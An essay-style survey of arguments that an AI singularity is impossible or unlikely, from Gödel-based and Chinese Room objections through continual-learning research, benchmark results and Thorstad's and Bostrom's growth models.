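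Most logicians reject the inference, for a reason that Hilary Putnam gave in 1960. The reasoning above establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, a human has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that F, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. People can be confident that simple systems are consistent, but they have much less reason for confidence about a system rich enough to prove everything a mathematician would accept. Experts have been badly wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

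A mathematician might therefore be equivalent to a program in two ways that the argument overlooks. The program might be inconsistent, as people's beliefs often are. Or it might be consistent, but the mathematician can never establish this, or can never find out which program it is. Simon therefore holds that the argument depends mainly on one doubtful premise, that humans can come to know the Gödel sentence of every consistent system.

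Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) recasts his conclusion as a theorem about reasoning agents that need not be infallible. Dropping the assumption of infallibility removes one objection to Lucas, but an either-or statement does not show that the human mind surpasses the machine.

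The argument also fits present AI badly, because a language model guesses, makes mistakes and corrects some of them, rather than printing only theorems that follow from fixed axioms. It can assert that G is true on the same grounds as a person. A program can also add "F is consistent" to its axioms, which gives a stronger system that proves G. The new system has its own Gödel sentence, but the same is true for a human who takes that step.

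Even a sound version of the argument would establish only that human mathematicians have one ability that programs lack. Someone would still have to show that designing better AI depends on that ability, and nothing in designing chips or training neural networks obviously does. Penrose suspected that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no ordinary computer can imitate. If he was right, engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same physics. That machine would count as AI in Chalmers's broad sense, though not as programmed AI.

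### Understanding and the Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the instructions and passes out other shapes. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what they mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise handles symbols by their shape alone, so running the right program cannot be enough for understanding.

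Many critics reply that the man, book and notes together form a system that understands Chinese, even though the man alone does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. His critics say that the man's head would then contain a separate understanding of Chinese that he could not access. Philosophers have argued over this for more than forty years without settling it.

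A singularity does not depend on whether anything in the Chinese room understands Chinese, because Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect. Suppose someone passes in a request, in Chinese, for a better way to train neural networks. By hypothesis, the reply is as good as a Chinese-speaking expert's. People outside carry it out, and the next model is more capable, which completes one round of Good's loop.

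It may be true that no rule book could give such answers without understanding, but this objection abandons Searle's argument, which assumes that the room answers well. It also turns a philosophical question into an empirical one, because a lack of understanding would then show up as bad answers. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) take roughly this position in *Why machines do not understand*. They argue that a machine can only partly emulate a mind, as a forecast partly emulates the weather, and that machines will never have a will or consciousness. Their evidence is the claim that complex systems resist modelling, so their view is no stronger than that claim.

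The comparison with weather is also weak because some simulations produce the same results as the original. A simulated storm gets no one wet, but a simulated pocket calculator gives the correct sum, and an algorithm from a simulated researcher runs just as well as one from a person. Rapaport makes the general point that an emulation of information processing can be the real thing.

Searle argued that running a program is not enough to make a machine think, whatever the machine. He did not deny that machines can think, and Rapaport quotes him as writing that human bodies and brains are themselves machines. If he was right, a programmed superintelligence would lack understanding and perhaps all experience, which would matter a good deal in deciding whether it deserved moral consideration. It would still count as superintelligent by Chalmers's standard, which is based only on behaviour. The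 philosopher Vincent Müller likewise defines AI by behaviour, as any artificial computational system whose complex behaviour helps it reach goals. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he discusses the ethics of using such systems, including the singularity, without deciding whether they have real intelligence or other mental properties.

### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus doubted that programs could match human performance. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the AI of his time, in which programmers tried to write down the rules and facts behind intelligent behaviour. He argued that human skill does not consist of such rules. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor has named. An experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and may be unable to state any rule that fits what she does. Dreyfus thought she had stopped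 using the learner's rules altogether, rather than learning to apply them faster or unconsciously.

He also argued that every rule has exceptions, so a program needs another rule for when to apply the first, and that rule has exceptions too. In his view, people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and shared way of life make a few things in any situation stand out as important. A program has none of these, so it must search through facts without a way to identify the relevant ones.

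Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written programs was largely right. In the 1980s companies built expert systems out of thousands of rules taken from interviews with specialists, and the systems tended to fail on cases the rules didn't cover. A spam filter that looks for the word "prize" fails in the same way when a friend writes about a school prize-giving.

Nobody has to state the rules of a skill for a system to learn it, and the skill may be as hard to put into words as the driver's. A computer calculates the network's output by fixed arithmetic, but this doesn't show that the network's skill consists of following rules. The driver's neurons also obey fixed laws, and Dreyfus never thought this made driving a matter of following rules.

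Dreyfus himself treated neural networks as a serious alternative to written rules in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. Two situations can be alike in countless ways, and a network without a human body, needs or emotions might pick out likenesses that no person would care about. The worry is sensible, since networks do sometimes learn the wrong lesson from their examples. Yet language models have learned much more from text alone than his argument would suggest, probably because human writing is full of evidence about what people find relevant.

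His argument holds up better for physical skill. Landgrebe and Smith argue something similar about what they call practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness and for which, they say, no training data could ever exist. That claim is too strong, since a robot can record its own movements and learn from the ones that fail. But such records are much scarcer than text, and the shortage could delay machines that repair pipes or look after children. It would delay AI research less, since people do most of that work at a keyboard, although factories and power stations would still need skilled people or robots.

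### Learning human behaviour from examples

The newest of these arguments includes a formal proof and applies directly to learned systems. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thought is computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists. They claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of time or data would be enough. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a problem of size 10 takes 1,024 steps and one of size 300 takes about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

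They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. A string of *n* binary digits describes each situation *s*, and a shorter or longer string describes each possible behaviour. For each situation, B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show, and B is the set of all behaviours. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of human situations and behaviours, though each one costs time. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

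Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If a human might give 10 of 1,000 possible replies to a remark, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must not be negligible.

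The other assumptions are generous too. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Real engineers work under worse conditions, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the real problem must be at least as hard.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string *x* with a single digit *y* attached. The solver is promised that either some short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.

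Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the examples from the puzzle, treating *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the best program after enough repetitions beat a coin toss, the perfect predictor would have to exist, and otherwise it would not. The method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly. That is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

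Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified the flaw in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to examples from an arbitrary source. He explains that human behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess. A method that exploits such structure could succeed with people and fail on the puzzle without contradiction. If the method must instead work on every source that a computer can sample efficiently, the theorem is about learning in general, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples.

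He also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that computers have already learned. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of pictures, every step works equally well, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The proof would also imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than mid-grey is intractable, although this is trivial.

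Van Rooij stresses that the theorem does not cover every distribution, only those that a computer can sample in reasonable time. Guerzhoy answers that these still include the output of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable, which nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour. One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out difficult algorithms with pen and paper, but learning becomes easier if the training data include the steps they write down. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the failure to learn is weak evidence about intelligence.

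Arguments from computational difficulty often mistakenly assume that if a class of problems is hard, the cases people care about must be hard too. The class may be hard only because it contains some extremely difficult cases. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) examines a parallel argument about mathematics, based on the fact that finding proofs is provably hard. That result concerns a problem with infinitely many instances, so it doesn't show that any particular theorem worth having is out of reach.

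Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable. A valid proof on either side would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The right bias can make an otherwise hopeless search manageable, and image-recognition networks had such a bias.

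*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either the standard assumption that some problems are intractable for any physical process is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is evidence against the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, but it does not apply to the narrower problem in the theorem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour.

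Van Rooij and colleagues also maintain that existing AI systems fail even their low standard and are mere "decoys" of human thought. A chatbot asked for the capital of France, however, does far better than a random choice among all possible strings of words. They can reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow more complex, but then it implies nothing about performance at any particular level of complexity, including the level at which AI laboratories work.

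### Which arguments would rule out a singularity

Only Landgrebe and Smith's argument, if sound, would rule out programmed superintelligence altogether, including by the indirect route. Programs could still outperform people in narrow fields. If AI research turned out to be narrow enough, technology could accelerate sharply without any machine matching general human intelligence.

Lucas and Penrose's argument would rule out a program that equalled human mathematicians in every respect. To rule out a singularity, they would need another premise, that AI cannot improve itself without the ability they say programs lack. Dreyfus's argument would rule out a superintelligence whose rules were written by hand, which hardly anyone is now trying to build. His later doubts about neural networks mainly concern whether a machine without a body could share human judgement and skill.

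Even if its proof were repaired, van Rooij and colleagues' theorem would rule out only a machine that learned to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour. A system trained by trial and error to find better algorithms need not behave like a human, and a superhuman chess program already plays moves that no human would. Searle's argument would rule out understanding, and perhaps consciousness, in a machine that merely runs a program, but it would not rule out anything the machine could do, including designing its successor.

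## The case that today's models lack something essential

Many critics of the singularity accept that a machine could become superintelligent but deny that present methods will produce one. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, gathered the most common reasons in the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (summer 2026), after Altman's podcast remark. They argue that a language model cannot learn or make itself smarter while people use it, because its weights stay fixed, and that it has no goals of its own and no body. They also deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, since AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

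The point about the ladder is a good reason to distrust talk of AI "catching up" with people. Riemer and Peter think people talk this way because the systems write as we do, an illusion they call "anthropomorphic seduction" in the extracts printed by The Week. But a feedback loop requires AI to be good at the work that produces better AI, whether or not intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and such a system might never learn everyday skills like tying a shoelace.

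The lack of goals is a weaker objection than it sounds, because whoever starts an agent gives it a goal, and that goal can be "train a better model". Whether AI would ever adopt aims that nobody gave it matters a great deal for some arguments about risk, but much less for whether the self-improvement loop is possible. A body matters for repairing pipes, as Dreyfus's argument suggested, but less for work at a keyboard.

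The remaining argument is that a model's weights are fixed, so it doesn't retain what it learns on the job. Nick Bostrom told Business Insider that using current AI is like working with a brilliant and extremely well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". An employee spends months finding out which database is unreliable, which colleague checks the figures and which shortcuts cause trouble later. A model can read notes about all this, but it has to read them again each time and loses whatever nobody wrote down.

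Such doubts were common among researchers not long ago. In a survey published in March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This result is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most of the progress described below. The question also covered only the direct route to AGI.

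### What LeCun and Sutton want instead

Two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, have started companies to build a different kind of AI. One of them, Yann LeCun, spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta before leaving to found AMI, which raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In September he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"*, 2026).

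LeCun's main reason is that text is a thin record of the world. In talks he has often used a rough calculation. A large model trains on about 30 trillion word fragments of some 3 bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 2 million bytes a second, which gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

By this calculation, a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the model has from more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Each moment of vision is almost identical to the next, and children who are blind from birth grow up no less intelligent. The calculation does support the narrower claim that text leaves out much of what people know about how things fall, slide and break.

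His alternative is a "world model", trained to predict what will happen in a scene. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the flutter of individual leaves. LeCun's design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts a summary. An encoder *f* turns the present scene *x* into a list of numbers, a predictor *g* estimates the list for the next scene *y*, and training reduces

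‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖².

The encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable. If it turned every scene into a row of zeros, it would have no error, so the training includes a further condition to prevent this. An agent could use such a model to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

A world model would still have to keep learning. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*", and that what looks like machine learning is the work of engineers who choose the data, order the stages of training and write the scoring rules.

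Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture in which a System A learns by observation, a System B learns by acting, and a System M decides when to switch between them. A toddler with a new toy switches without instruction, sometimes trying the toy out and sometimes watching another child. The proposal is a roadmap, and they have not built the whole system, but they clearly identify what people still supply to today's models.

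Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error, argued in a 2025 interview published by Patel, *Richard Sutton*, that a language model copies people who have a model of the world but has none itself. He said it also has no goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change anything in the outside world. In his view, a conversation doesn't reveal what the right reply would have been, and the model's weights don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that models often notice a wrong approach halfway through a problem and start again, and that one had won gold at the mathematical olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation, whereas it has to learn about the physical world from experience.

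In 2026 Sutton stated the limitation more precisely. He argues in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* that discovery takes variation, evaluation and the retention of what works, and that a system that only generates text lacks the evaluation. He grants that systems with a way to test their output, such as the proof-finder AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code, are "capable of true creativity and true discovery". This is a large concession, because present methods already include agents that carry out all three steps. Such an agent alters a training program, runs it, measures the error and keeps the change if the error falls.

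Sutton's remaining objection is that the world is far too large for anyone to prepare a model for it in advance, which he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they reject artificial training data as a substitute for experience, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one and people have to decide what goes into it. Javed asks who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns in real time on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models*.

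The hypothesis is persuasive for Javed's example, a drone that must steer by echoes. It is less persuasive for AI research, where an experiment is a real training run and doesn't need a simulated world.

### How a model with fixed weights could still improve AI

Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine, and his argument doesn't require the machine to alter itself. Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of model A, all with the same fixed weights. The copies write training code, filter text, build practice tasks and compare small experiments. The company uses their saved work to train model B, which starts with new weights and ends up more capable. Copies of B then help to make model C. The models improve from one generation to the next, although none of them has changed itself.

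Bostrom compares today's models to a recruit who never gets past the first day, because they don't build up experience on the job. But developers release a more capable model every few months. The new model can read notes that the old one left, and the developer may have included those notes in its training data.

This reply succeeds against the claim that fixed weights make recursive self-improvement impossible, but fixed weights could still slow it down. A lesson learned in March may have to wait for a training run that ends in September. Training time also sets a minimum length for each generation, so Chalmers's series of ever shorter doublings could not continue forever. If a generation took at least two months, 12 generations would take at least two years, which would still be extremely fast by the standards of any other technology.

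The reply also holds only if model A can do good research without learning anything lasting while it works. If a project depends on a feel for the problem that takes a year to acquire and that nobody can write down, the copies of A may never produce B. Someone also has to run the assembly line that Dupoux and colleagues describe, and as long as people choose the data and the tests, improvement depends on them. Javed is therefore right to ask about the engineers' holiday, but the answer could change as AI takes over their work.

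Some researchers think that lasting changes to the weights may not be needed at all. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a model's context, the input it can draw on at one time, could hold six months of experience, it might learn the job without any new training. In Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*|

The hope that models could learn on the job by keeping more in context faces several objections. A context that grows with every task becomes too expensive to use. People compress what they learn, which seems to help them apply it elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel that models may do worse when a context is much longer than those they trained on. Patel also considers it wasteful that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to serving users while very little of what happens there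 improves the model.

### Continual learning in late 2026

Continual learning means lasting change in a system's abilities from its own experience while it is in use. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores each skill across many weights, and each weight serves many skills, so adjusting the weights for a new task damages old skills. The brain seems to avoid this partly by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus and transferring them slowly to the rest of the cortex, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

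Researchers have several partial remedies. They can mix old examples into the new training, add fresh capacity for new skills, or protect the weights that matter most. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, does the last of these by training on

L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here L_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the old value of each weight, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Training then mainly changes the weights that matter least to the old tasks, but after enough new tasks, few such weights remain.

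Google's Nested Learning lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. Its prototype, Hope, did better than a standard transformer on several language tests. IBM's Gabe Goodhart says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results do not solve forgetting. He adds that companies might keep weights fixed for commercial reasons even if they could do otherwise, because customers want a system that worked yesterday to work today, and a model that changes with each user is hard to test.

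In January 2026, Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. Published tests give the prediction little support. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much systems gained from experience, separately from their initial ability. Agents often inferred too much from the latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned. Leaving earlier work in the context worked better than using software designed to manage memory.

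The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 professional tasks, each made up of five assignments, with later ones drawing on earlier ones. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the test did not include the newest models.

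Those figures look worse for learning than they are. Imagine an agent that passes three quarters of the levels it reaches, whatever their position. It would pass

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) ÷ 5 ≈ 46%

of all levels and complete 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the ladders. The best system's results are close to this. They could therefore reflect ordinary mistakes that cut off the later levels, and the total alone does not reveal how much the agent learned on the way.

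*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) made a more informative comparison, between the same agents with and without memory of their earlier work. The study gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from problem to problem, and the other started afresh. A quarter of the way through the time, the versions with memory led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and the version with memory was still ahead for only two of the five agents. On short problems, then, forgetting slowed the agents more than it worsened their final results. It might matter more in a project lasting months, because an agent without memory could spend most of its time rediscovering things.

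The most direct challenge to fixed weights came in November. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its marked answers to practice problems and a limited number of chances to run itself. They blocked the usual training calculations, so the model had to write any changes through its own reasoning. One operation it could use replaces a matrix of weights *W* with

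W − αuuᵀW,

which weakens by a fraction α whatever the matrix contributes in a chosen direction *u*. The model compared its internal activity on good and bad answers, made an edit and tested it. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or ruined themselves.

The result from Fan and colleagues refutes the flat claim that a language model cannot improve itself. The improvement was modest, though, and much of it seems to have come from reducing repetition. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. In five of eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit. Recursive self-improvement would also require edits that build on earlier ones, but each session began from the original weights.

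### How the predictions have fared

Predictions about what neural networks cannot do have a poor record. An older viewpoint in Communications of the ACM called the jump from deep learning to superintelligence "more than fanciful", because nearly all the advances relied on labelled examples and concerned narrow tasks such as recognising images. Language models have since learned from unlabelled text, and a single model can translate, write programs and prove theorems.

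The table below lists some recent tests and problems alongside the results by late 2026. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no stated rules or aim, and people can solve all of them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the first two tests, verified the ARC scores, and the research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath. All the late scores are from OpenAI models.

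| Test or problem | Earlier position | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% with the standard setup, 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow | a Millennium Prize problem since 2000 | solved in September |
| Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | open since 1859 | proved in November |

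The result on ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on Riemer and Peter's argument. A player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error, so a model with fixed weights did learn while playing, at least within one game. However, it has no way to keep what it learned. The gap between 70.3% and 100% shows how much can depend on the hand-written program around a model. Developers also had eight months to practise on similar games, whereas a person can play without that preparation.

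Progress in mathematics surprised even people who expected it to be rapid. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and that forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof produced with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. The problem was the latest of hundreds of long-standing ones that people had solved with AI since September.

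Gary Marcus wrote his objections before these results. He holds that intelligence has many dimensions, that progress on some implies little about others, and that no singularity will come this decade. About 18 months earlier, for a bet, he had listed ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, AI could do at most two of them when he wrote his objections. The list includes turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check and learning almost any new video game within hours. AI has improved a lot at both since he counted. Other items, such as writing prize-winning books with little human help, remain open. Marcus also points to companies that cut staff because of AI and later quietly hired people again, which is fair evidence that present models make poor replacements for many workers. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, whose work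 is easier to score than most office work.

### Judgement, scarce experience and the choice of goals

A proof either passes the checker or fails, and solvers of ARC puzzles also eventually learn whether they succeeded. Much human judgement concerns questions without such clear answers, such as whether a friend needs advice or just company. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This would seem absurd only to someone who assumes that intelligence is a single scale, which Riemer and Peter reject.

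A clear measure of success may not be enough either. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, yet AI has improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at programming. Patel's explanation is that a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a programming task, but cannot send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout without being blocked, and so must first build a copy of the shop. Developers have no faithful copy of winning an election or founding a rocket company. The result takes years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the attempt to see which decision made the difference. People learn such skills from very few attempts. If present methods lack something essential, it is most likely the ability to learn in this way, and high scores on tests that developers can repeat at will are little evidence that models have gained it.

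AI research lies between mathematics and politics in this respect. Developers can repeat small experiments thousands of times but can afford only a few of the largest training runs, so they must decide what to try in those runs by judgement, with little experience to draw on.

The mathematical results also leave open whether today's models can choose their own questions. People had recognized the Riemann hypothesis as a great problem for well over a century. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he decided to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous case, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude supplied central steps that astonished a specialist, but a person chose the problem and the initial approach.

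This matters less in AI research because, as Patel argued, a company wants only a recipe that trains a better model, and it can set the same goal for every generation. Someone would still have to notice if the scores stopped measuring the abilities people cared about.

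## The case that AI will keep improving without a runaway

Someone can accept nearly everything in the case for present methods, including AI that does much of AI research, and still deny that a singularity will follow. On this view, each generation of AI helps build the next, but the gains shrink or run into obstacles that more intelligence does not remove. People who hold this view often still expect machines to surpass humans.

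### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the hypothesis's further claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it takes 20. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

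Thorstad considers runaway growth so unusual that claims of it need very strong evidence, because quantities that grow fast usually slow down. A famous 1960 model fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in the projections he cites, population levels off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. He expects AI systems that do research to face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

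Bottlenecks are his next reason. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of a process *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole process then runs

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s)

times faster, which never reaches 10 however large *s* becomes. Some bottlenecks are physical, and Thorstad counts physical limits as a further reason for doubt. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

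### Exponential hardware, linear gains

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He relies on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which covers chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Since 1990, the computing power used in these fields had grown by 38 to 145% a year, depending on the field, while performance had risen roughly in a straight line.

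A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program that examines every possibility needs about 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead. In Go the figure is about 250. Good programs ignore most of the possibilities, but the work still multiplies with each move. The work also multiplies in weather forecasting, which divides the air into boxes and moves forward in short steps of time. Halving the sides of the boxes and the length of the steps takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much calculation, but it extends the useful forecast only a little because small errors grow rapidly.

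Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would believe.

Whether progress counts as linear depends on the scale, which weakens this argument. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly by its rating, but its odds against any fixed opponent grow exponentially. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, made the general point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Linear gains in rating took chess programs past every human player. The record is good evidence that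 faster hardware alone won't cause an explosion, but not that machines will stay near the human level.

### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in design ability, he said, meant that Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is weak evidence about whether gains would stay as large over many generations. He also thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but designed no computers.

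Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, which he called optimisation power, by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = kI, and growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. This gives dI/dt = kI², so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. His own version also includes a constant amount of outside effort, and in it intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

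Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law rose enormously and that hardware capacity is a poor measure of intelligence. This is his strongest reply, because the historical record Bostrom appealed to suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

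Thorstad also agrees with Bostrom that better hardware and larger training datasets would improve AI, but he sees no reason to expect the gains to last through an intelligence explosion. A single software insight might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad finds this too speculative because Bostrom gave no evidence that one would. Thorstad underrated data, however. He reasonably doubted that an AI would gain superintelligence by absorbing the whole Library of Congress, but training on enormous amounts of text has since produced far more general ability than his discussion would lead a reader to expect.

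Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Patel's forecast of about six years of progress in one year might require only research of that kind. So even if Thorstad is right that intelligence will not grow a thousandfold in a burst, he could be wrong about the next five years.

### Walsh's earlier arguments

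Walsh had made several of the same points in 2016, though he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He argued that speed is not intelligence, since a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. He saw no reason for the human level to be a tipping point. He also distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to become better at learning tasks. For example, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but recognising speech had not made the learning algorithms any better, and people had made every advance in them.

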